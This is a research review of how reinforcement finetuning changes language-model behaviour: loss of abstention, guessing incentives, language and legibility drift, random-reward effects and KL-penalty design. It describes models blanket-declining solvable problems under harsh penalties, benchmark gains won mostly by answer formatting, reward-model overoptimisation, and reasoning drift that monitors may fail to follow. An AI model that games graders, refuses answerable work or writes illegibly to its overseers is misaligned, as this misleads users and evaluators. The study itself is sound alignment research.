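When only right answers are rewarded, "I don't know" gets no reward on solvable problems, so its reward gap is negative wherever the model sometimes finds the answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested whether the resulting decline in "I don't know" responses carries over to problems that have no answer.

They used PPO to train four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In a manual check, about 87% of its alterations worked. The prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

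All four models declined fewer unanswerable questions after ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had declined 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems before training, and declined only 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. For the same model, the results were:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
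|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 57% | 50% |

Two of the other models responded similarly. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, changed little until 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

The result on factual questions doesn't establish that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, which is how Shi and colleagues interpret it. The test contained only unanswerable questions, and all the answerable tests were in maths, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100%.

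The reward for saying "I don't know" can explain the lost accuracy. Suppose the model cannot tell altered problems from solvable ones. With 10% altered, "I don't know" earns 0.1 on average, while an attempt earns 0.9 times the chance of solving a solvable problem. Declining therefore earns more whenever that chance is below 11%. With 30% altered, the break-even point rises to 43%, and with half altered, an attempt never earns more than declining. Real models can partly tell the difference, so they lose less accuracy than this suggests, but the loss grows with the share of altered problems. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% with no altered problems to 45% when they made up half of the training set.

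### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing context or answers nobody knows. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A language-model judge, which was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, decided whether each response abstained.

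Two reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The drop also appeared on maths and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. But both models had learned from written reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Tülu 3's checkpoints from each training stage give more direct evidence. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell after training with verifiable rewards. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

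When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 tokens to 4,096, accuracy improved but abstention stayed flat or got worse. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable, but their outputs don't reflect it.

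A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without making the models decline many more answerable questions. This suggests that part of the loss in abstention lies in what the model tends to say, which is easier to change than what it can work out. The models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

### Why guessing pays

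*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most grading makes guessing the best policy. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average by answering than by declining.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above a threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t), because

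p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0 exactly when p > t

The table gives the expected score for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | 20% chance of being right | 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 point | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 points | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Without a penalty, the model should answer both questions. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only the second, and with a penalty of 3 points, it should decline both.

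Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh the resulting incentive to guess, so the established benchmarks should penalise errors and state in their instructions how confident a model should be before answering.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much the benchmarks are to blame. Developers choose their training rewards, so a team that accepts a lower accuracy score can penalise errors even if the leaderboards don't. The argument also describes the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chances of being right, and training may not produce that policy.

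### When the penalty is too high

Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school maths problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, an attempt scores zero on average when the penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3 points. They predicted that with a larger penalty the model would learn to claim ignorance even on problems it could solve.

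With a penalty of about 9 points, two runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of the problems. With a penalty of about 3, still above the predicted limit, the model kept answering in a single run. Its accuracy may have improved quickly enough to make attempts worthwhile again. Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed this mechanism on logic puzzles by comparing normal runs with runs where rewards were random, but they didn't repeat that comparison for "I don't know".

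By the formula from Kalai and colleagues, a model facing a penalty of 9 should still answer the problems it has more than a 90% chance of getting right. The model declined far more often than the formula predicts, probably because each update raised its tendency to decline across many problems at once, before it had learned to separate easy ones from hard ones.

A collapsed model has little chance to recover. If all eight samples in a GRPO group are "I don't know", their advantages are zero, so the group does not move the model back towards answering. A KL penalty may not prevent the collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a KL penalty leaves more room for collapse than a direct penalty on changes to the weights.

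Partial credit for "I don't know" can set the same threshold as a penalty for wrong answers, without negative scores. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a credit of 0.75 makes answering worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right, just as a 3-point penalty does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Too much credit should carry the same risk of collapse as too large a penalty, because the comparison between answering and declining is the same.

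It is therefore worth measuring the starting model's accuracy before choosing a penalty. A team can begin with a penalty below the break-even point and raise it as accuracy improves, while tracking how many solvable problems the model declines. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a schedule like this on their logic puzzles. When they used one reward from the start of training, the model's rate of honest answers fell to 4–15%. When they introduced the same reward after preliminary training had raised the model's success rate, it continued to give the honest answer at least 67% of the time.

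## Language, legibility and other properties the reward ignores

Rewards that score answers only as right or wrong favour guessing, which explains why models abstain less. It is harder to explain why a model rewarded only for its final answers starts to switch languages in its reasoning, or to write sentences that people struggle to follow. The change may be random drift that the reward doesn't penalise, or the reward may favour it in a way nobody noticed. A team can forecast the direction of the change from reward scores only in the second case.

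### What the theorems on language drift prove

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as its average divergence from human writing:

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute P, so the definition is for proofs rather than measurement. LD becomes large when the model gives very low probability to something people would plausibly write.

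They prove three theorems:

- **Rewarding final answers permits unlimited drift.** The proof takes any starting model and mixes in more and more of a policy that always gives the best answer, preceded by the reasoning people would be least likely to write.
- **Supervised fine-tuning limits drift.** The examples are fixed. A model that fits them at least as well as it did at the start can only get so far from them, and therefore from human writing.
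- **Any limit on drift costs some reward.** For every cap on LD, there is a looser cap that allows a higher expected reward.

The sequence of models in the first proof is constructed by hand, and training algorithms need not follow it. The limit in the second theorem may be very high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift more than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

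The proof of the third result relies on the best policy's certainty rather than its wording. That policy puts all its probability on one answer, while people sometimes give others, so its LD is infinite however plainly it writes. The proof therefore doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must harm performance, although the result seems to imply this and Sullivan and Koller suggest as much. Suppose people get a sum right 90% of the time, and a model words its right and wrong answers exactly as they do. If the model is also right 90% of the time, its LD is zero. If its error rate falls to one in a thousand, its LD rises to 0.37 nats, and at one in a million it is 1.06, even though its sentences are no harder to read.

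Sullivan and Koller reply that changing only the answers still counts as language drift. They argue that if a model gives typical human reasoning and then a right answer to a problem people can't solve, its words must have changed their meaning. But they overlook correct reasoning in ordinary words that few people would have thought of, such as a new but readable proof. The theorem also doesn't show, as they acknowledge, how much a given limit reduces the reward, and for some tasks the reduction may be negligible.

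### Why training often stays close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Models that reached the same accuracy through supervised fine-tuning lost much more of their earlier ability and moved further from the starting model.

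The important difference was that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples. A method that learned only from the model's own correct samples behaved like GRPO, while one that used right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like supervised training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's reduced forgetting to the model's own samples rather than the KL penalty. It found that supervised training forgets much less when its examples are regularly resampled from the current model.

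Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training with a right/wrong reward converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. For a single prompt, with no restriction on the policy, this is the starting model with its wrong responses removed. Its distance from the starting model is

KL(π* ‖ π₀) = −log(share of starting responses that are right)

That is 0.5 nats if 60% of the responses were right, and 4.6 nats if only 1% were.

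The same calculation shows what happens to a property the reward ignores. Suppose 10% of the starting responses mix two languages. If the mixed responses are right as often as the others, their share stays at 10%. If they are right 60% of the time and the others 40%, their share rises to 14%. On a hard problem, where mixed responses succeed 1% of the time and the others 0.1%, it rises to 53%. Such a property can therefore drift a lot on hard problems even when the model stays as close as possible to the starting model, because the few responses that succeed may be unusual.

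### Experiments on new tasks

Sullivan and Koller likewise expected language to drift most when a task is new to the model. They trained small pretrained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on GSM8K, five times each with supervised examples and five times with a variant of GRPO. Before training, Qwen solved about 61% of the problems, Llama about 8% and Gemma 3%. Qwen often went on to invent more questions after answering, so most of its gain came from learning to stop.

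One study measured legibility by cutting each solution off at several points and having three small chat models guess its final answer without seeing the question. Llama's and Gemma's solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even when the checkpoints compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

This fits the hypothesis, but three models is a small sample, and Qwen may differ from the others in more than its familiarity with the task. The test is also sensitive to how a solution is structured. Even in plain English, an answer is harder to guess from a partial reading if the solution reaches it in the last line than if it gets there halfway. The printed examples are readable but stilted, such as a Llama solution that calls a $100 grooming fee "the total cost of the dog".

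Sullivan and Koller then had runs of the same model read each other's solutions. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained by reinforcement learning were less legible to each other than the supervised runs were. A shared dialect should have made their solutions easy for each other to follow, so the wording seems to have differed between runs, even though legibility fell on average for both models. The runs may still share part of the drift, because legibility fell less for these readers than for the chat models.

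### When a reward without a language term favours English

Language mixing is the best-known case of this drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing this made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller cite this loss in support of their third theorem. A simpler explanation is that mixing helped the model reach right answers, in which case the reward indirectly favored it. A 2025 experiment by Yihao Li and colleagues, cited in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with this explanation. Restricting a bilingual model's reasoning to one language lowered its MATH-500 score by 5.6 points, though some of that loss may come from blocking a pattern the model had already learned.

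Raj and colleagues studied the language of the final answer. They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. The tasks were maths, structured outputs such as JSON, workplace tool use and multiple-choice questions. The reward did not depend on language, script or length.

On XQuAD, the model answers a question by quoting from a passage, and the F1 score measures word overlap with the reference answer. F1 rose by 11.71 points in English and fell by 19.32 in the Indian languages. The share of Indian-language questions answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. More lenient grading barely changed the score. Scores improved on several other Indian-language tasks, including translation, so the model had not simply lost its command of these languages.

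When a prompt in the training samples drew answers in both scripts, the Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more reward on average (95% interval 0.149 to 0.187). The gap was almost zero for maths but about 0.25 for structured outputs and workplace tasks, where English field names and commands can satisfy the grader. If this gap caused the drift, the preference for Latin script must have spread from those tasks to questions about passages.

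The evidence for a causal link is incomplete. Answers to the same prompt could also differ in correctness or format, and the gap shrank to 0.066 when short answers were included. The surviving logs come mostly from early in training. By step 40, a fresh sample contained no prompts with answers in both scripts, so the gap could not be measured in that sample. A team that looks for such a gap only after noticing the drift may be unable to measure it.

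### What a language reward recovered and what it cost

Raj and colleagues also trained a sibling model from the same starting point. It had an extra set of Indian-language instructions, with the reward

task score + 0.3 × (share of answer words in the requested script) − 0.3 × repetition

The reward's language term covered only the final answer, so the model could still reason in English. An earlier version trained only on Indian-language prompts began answering English questions in Indian scripts, so about a tenth of the prompts for the later version were in English.

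| Benchmark | Starting model | No language term | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, Indian languages (exact match) | 18.8 | 12.9 | 32.0 |
| Instruction following in Hindi | 52.7 | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |

The sibling model recovered the lost abilities but did worse at programming, exam questions and competition maths. Neither result can be attributed to the language term alone, because the training tasks, group size and other settings also changed. The term didn't reliably keep output in the right script. On one set of translated instructions, the share of output in the right script fell from 95.1% before training to 84.6% after.

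The sibling model also acquired a habit that no reward term covered. After tool-use training that alternated one call with one result, it usually made a single call even when a benchmark expected several at once. When given another turn, it made the missing call in 95 of 96 cases.

A second round replaced the mechanical checks with a reward model that scored the whole answer. XQuAD F1 in the Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 17.7 within 20 steps. The reward model may have scored fuller answers higher than short quotations, though Raj and colleagues didn't measure this. Including text in what a reward model scores therefore doesn't protect it if the model gives higher scores to something else.

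Distillation repaired most of the damage. Raj and colleagues trained the damaged model to match the next-token probabilities of the earlier sibling, with no reward, and F1 recovered to 47.1 in 20 steps. They tested the repaired model only on this benchmark, and most of their comparisons, including the one between the two branches, rest on one training run each.

### A maths gain that came mostly from boxes

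The model without a language term gained 36 points on MATH, a benchmark that expects the final answer inside a "boxed" marker. Raj and colleagues split the score into its parts:

score = (share boxed × accuracy when boxed) + (share unboxed × accuracy when unboxed)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a box | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy when boxed | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy when unboxed | 1.5% | 11.4% |

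Across all 5,000 problems, the gain was 34.8 points. Boxing answers to another 36.4% of the problems, at the original accuracy of 91.1%, accounts for 33.1 points, or 95% of the gain. Higher accuracy among boxed answers adds only 1.4 points.

The cosmetic share of the improvement may be smaller than 95%, because some of the unboxed answers may have been wrong or unfinished, and training may have taught the model to solve those problems as well as to box the results. Raj and colleagues didn't regrade them. But the starting model already scored 72.9% on AIME 2025, a much harder test, and training raised that by only 1.5 points. A model this capable could probably already solve more than half of MATH, so much of the gain probably came from formatting, as with the answer wrapper in the study by Du and colleagues. A team can check this by regrading all the answers with a method that accepts any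 format.

### Random rewards

A reward assigned by coin toss is unrelated to every property of the output, so the covariance rule predicts no drift on average. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found a large change when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The share of its maths solutions that contained Python code rose from 65% to 95.6%, although the model could not run the code. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Before training, about 61% of solutions with code were correct, compared with 28% of the others, so a shift towards code could raise accuracy by itself.

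Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, which in GRPO, as in PPO, limits how much each token's probability can change. With a 20% limit, a token at 50% probability can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could favour behaviours that are already common. When they removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, depending on the random seed.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculate that clipping makes outputs less varied but that its bias is too small to act as a learning signal. They also report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. A third explanation is that the model had memorised the benchmark. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. Memorised answers could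 explain the higher accuracy, but they would not by themselves explain the greater use of code.

The direction of drift also depends on the model and the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers made Qwen2.5-7B use less code on logic puzzles, while random rewards had no significant effect. Shao and colleagues saw little or no benefit from random rewards in most models outside the Qwen family.

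A single run can easily miss such an effect. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated random-reward training eight times on one OLMo-2 checkpoint. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, but the gain came from four runs, which reached 59–77.5%. The checkpoint came from mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. Across twelve such checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

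Mao and colleagues also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the later checkpoint had generated the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The effect of random rewards therefore depends partly on the starting model.

### Telling indifference from an unnoticed gap

Consistent outputs are not enough to show that a reward favours a property. *What am I if not an AI* reports that models trained on a reward for AI self-reference, engagement and coherence came to describe themselves as people. The Mistral model nearly always said it was Catholic, and usually an American immigrant or the child of immigrants. The Llama model described a different person each time, but always an outdoorsy, working-class American. None of the three scores measures religion, nationality or class. Further training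 runs would be needed to tell whether the same traits would emerge again, because repeated samples from one trained model show only the traits that model settled on.

A team can separate the possible causes of drift by combining three measurements. It can measure the reward gap between the two forms in samples from the starting model, before one form crowds out the other. It can also measure the direction of drift across several runs that differ only in their seed, and in control runs with random rewards on the same prompts.

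| Gap in starting samples | Runs with the real reward | Runs with random rewards | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Agree | Scatter | The reward favours the property or something that comes with it |
| None found | Agree | Agree, in the same direction | The optimiser or the starting model |
| None found | Agree | Scatter | A gap the samples missed, or learning that spread from other prompts |
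| None found | Scatter | Scatter | Chance |

The best follow-up to the first row, on language, is to translate answers while keeping their content, code and field names the same, then score both versions. Raj and colleagues suggested this test but didn't run it. If the score gap remains, the grader rewards English itself. If it disappears, the English answers were probably better in some other way, and a language penalty might remove that improvement too.

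The number of runs matters because a few runs can easily agree by chance. If a property is equally likely to rise or fall, three runs will all move in the same direction 25% of the time, and six runs about 3% of the time. Detecting a jump that occurs in only some runs also takes several runs. If half of all runs jump, as in the eight runs by Mao and colleagues, a set of three will show no jump one time in eight.

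Teams should also compare wording across runs, because an average can hide differences. Two runs may become equally hard to read but develop different shorthand, and a monitor that has learned to follow one may not be able to follow the other.

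## Holding the model close to its starting point

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit drift, partly because it doesn't require them to know which properties might drift. It works well against text that the starting model would almost never write, but does little to stop the model from exaggerating a mild habit it started with.

### What a change costs

For each token in a sampled response, the training code computes a penalty by subtracting the token's log-probability under the starting model from its log-probability under the policy, then multiplying the difference by β. In the usual setup, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the code applies this penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response.

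If a yes/no property moves from a share p to a share q and nothing else changes, the cost per response is

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table applies this to the bullet-point example and to some other changes. The last column uses a β of 0.04.

| Change | Cost in nats | Charge in reward points |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted answers, 30% → 76% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Bulleted answers, 30% → 100% | 1.2 | 0.05 |
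| A rare word, from 0.1% of answers to 1% | 0.014 | 0.0006 |
| Average length, 100 → 230 tokens | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 50 strange tokens in every answer, each with a starting probability of 0.1% | 345 | 14 |

The length figure assumes that the starting model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token. Real answer lengths vary less than this assumption implies, so the same lengthening would move the model further from its starting point.

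With a reward gap of 0.5, a policy that always uses bullets gains an average of 0.35 points over the starting model and loses 0.05 to the penalty. The strange tokens would have to earn nearly 14 points to outweigh their penalty, so the penalty prevents gibberish but still allows the shift to bullets.

These KL divergences are small compared with those that real optimisation produces. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N when no scores tie. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) raised N to 1,000, about 6 nats, and then to 60,000, about 10 nats. Their PPO runs had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Six nats is enough for five independent habits to each rise from 30% of answers to 100%.

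A β large enough to limit the share of bullets would also stop most useful learning. Holding that share to 35% takes a β of about 2.2. Suppose the same model gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, and that answer scores 2 points above the rest. Training would raise the excellent answer's share to only 22% at β = 2.2, but to almost 100% at β = 0.04.

### A limit on distance, not direction

Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. A tight budget may even favour such changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and similar methods, found that models with smaller KL budgets relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

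Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for checks that accept some wrong answers. Suppose accepted responses come in two kinds, A and B. The training record looks the same whether A is right and B wrong or the other way round, so an update that makes B rarer could reduce either errors or correct answers. No method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. This limit applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the check. The result is worst-case, so a penalty can still help in a particular run if the errors are responses that the starting model rarely gives.

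The clearest measurement of the drawbacks of this approach comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) trained a Qwen model on data that passed on a tendency towards malicious responses, then compared KL penalties of different strengths with a "corridor" penalty, which applies only when an internal measure of the trait leaves a band around its starting value.

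| Control | Misaligned responses | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 |
| KL, weight 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 |
| KL, weight 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 |
| KL, weight 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 0.0 |

The KL penalty suppressed the trait, but only by also holding back progress on the task. Unlike the KL penalty, the corridor penalty requires someone to identify the trait first.

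### How the code estimates the penalty

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) sets out the common estimators. With α for the policy's probability of a token divided by the starting model's, two of them are

k1 = log α  and  k3 = 1/α + log α − 1

OpenAI used k1 to train InstructGPT, and DeepSeek used k3 to train DeepSeekMath, the model for which it introduced GRPO. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer has bullets, and training has raised the probability of bullets from 30% to 60%. The true divergence is 0.19 nats. The k1 estimate is +0.69 when the policy picks bullets and −0.56 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.19. The k3 estimate is 0.19 in both cases. Developers often prefer k3 because it is less noisy and never negative.

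An accurate estimate can still push the weights in the wrong direction, depending on where the code puts it. PPO traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with maths problems:

- k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and training was stable.
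- k1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without penalising anything. Several runs became unstable.
- k3 in the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every β they tried.
- k3 in the loss, the GRPO version, was stable but follows the gradient of a different quantity, the divergence taken in the opposite direction at each token.

At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with k1 in the reward scored 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, than the one trained with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% on maths and 4% on science.

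Shah and colleagues found that a larger β lowered accuracy with the GRPO version of the penalty too, so that version does restrain the model. *What Broke & Why* therefore overstates the case when it recommends putting the penalty in the reward because the GRPO version "barely regularizes". But the effect of a given β depends on the implementation. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so even if the answers' scores differ only because the reward slightly favors bullet points, the advantages are full-sized and the penalty is weak by comparison.

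### Setting β and moving the reference

A team can fix β in advance or let the code adjust it, raising it when the measured KL is above a target and lowering it when KL is below. An adaptive β makes runs with different reward scales easier to compare. But β keeps falling until KL reaches the target, even if the useful improvements have run out and the only changes left are habits that add little KL.

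Some teams also stop training when KL reaches a limit. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), KL overshot in ordinary runs and then came back down, so a rule that stops at the first crossing may end a run too soon. Waiting for several measurements in a row above the limit avoids this.

β can also fall on a schedule. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write database queries, with β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 in a run that had no penalty, where most of the fall came within 40 steps and accuracy then stalled. Even a tiny β can therefore slow the loss of variety.

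Another option is to reset the reference periodically, replacing the starting model in the penalty with the current policy. The responses are reweighted by the reward again after each reset, so under the exact solution, i rounds at coefficient β produce the same policy as one round at β/i. At β = 1, bullet use rises from 30% to 41% after one round and to 66% after three.

This equivalence doesn't hold in real runs. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate reward model to judge true quality. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and no fixed β did as well. They attribute the improvement to resets steering training towards regions where small changes to the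 policy barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. Resets made no difference in the largest Qwen model they tried.

These scores measure quality, which can improve while the policy's habits drift further at each reset. A team that uses resets should keep measuring KL and every property against the original starting model. The same caution applies to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), which blends the initial and current policies into one reference and reports more reward for a given KL. The paper measures its own method's KL against that blend, so a low value doesn't mean the policy stayed near its start.

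### The reward curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues gave the first careful account of how quality changes as a policy moves away from its start. They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, used its judgements to train smaller reward models, and optimised policies against those. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)
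- PPO: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. On the best-of-N curve, a policy that has gone four times as far in KL as the peak has lost the whole gain. On the PPO curve this happens at about 7.4 times. They had fitted the best-of-N formula to data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results at 10.

Nearly all their PPO runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty coefficient β made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping the run early would have. At a given KL, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but not the gold score. This is what one would expect if the penalty favors changes that raise the reward model's score with the least KL.

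The penalty experiment used one size of policy and one size of reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other settings. The result also concerns overall quality, and the weak link between KL and length in Park and colleagues' DPO runs suggests that individual properties need not follow a single curve.

### When rare errors have enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where no KL penalty helps. It arises when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

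Suppose the chance that a response from the starting model scores above t is 1/t³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces responses scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 times also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. Producing even higher scores even less often can make the divergence arbitrarily small for the same gain. If the chance were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence would be about 10 nats for both policies.

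In the heavy-tailed case, the average of e^(r/β) is infinite, so the exact solution doesn't exist for any β. If the huge scores are errors, the policy earns unlimited reward, but its answers are no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in their model, quality instead grows without limit as β shrinks when errors have light tails and are independent of quality.

In two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scores for random text and for a chat model's responses looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of random text was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raised the average score by about 0.02 points. Two reward models are a small sample, and the search covered a tiny part of the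 possible text. A reward with fixed limits, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, can't have heavy tails.

Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for everyday drift. The bullet-point example has no heavy tail, yet bullet points still come to dominate the output. Kwa and colleagues also note that the 2022 experiments showed over-optimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They suggest that the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality.

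### Why recipes for verifiable rewards dropped the penalty

Several teams that trained reasoning models in 2025 left the penalty out, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams, though Kimi's developers kept it for stability. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because training for long reasoning moves the model far from its start anyway. The penalty is also less necessary when rewards come from a mechanical check, which leaves less to exploit than a reward model does. Dropping it also avoids running the starting model on every response.

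*DAPO* introduced other controls, each with a narrower purpose:

- Its upper clipping limit is looser than the lower one (28% against 20%), so that rare tokens can gain probability and entropy doesn't collapse.
- It skips prompts where every sample is right or every sample is wrong.
- It weights all tokens equally, whatever the length of the response.
- It subtracts a growing penalty from responses longer than 16,384 tokens.

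With these changes, Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The published breakdown doesn't include the effect of removing the KL penalty. Of the four controls, only the length penalty directly limits a specific output property. Clipping limits only individual steps, so many small steps can still take the model far from its starting point.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that learning from its own samples also keeps a model close to its starting point. The order of training stages can help too. Chang and colleagues began with the stages whose rewards were hardest to exploit and left the preference reward for last, so the policy spent less time training on that reward.

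Whether a team can omit the KL penalty depends mostly on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues compared small Qwen models trained with no control, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the reward's gradient without referring to the starting model. The chat rows give win rates and the maths rows give accuracy.

| Task, reward and model size | Start | No control | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
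|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, mechanical check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, mechanical check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Maths, language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

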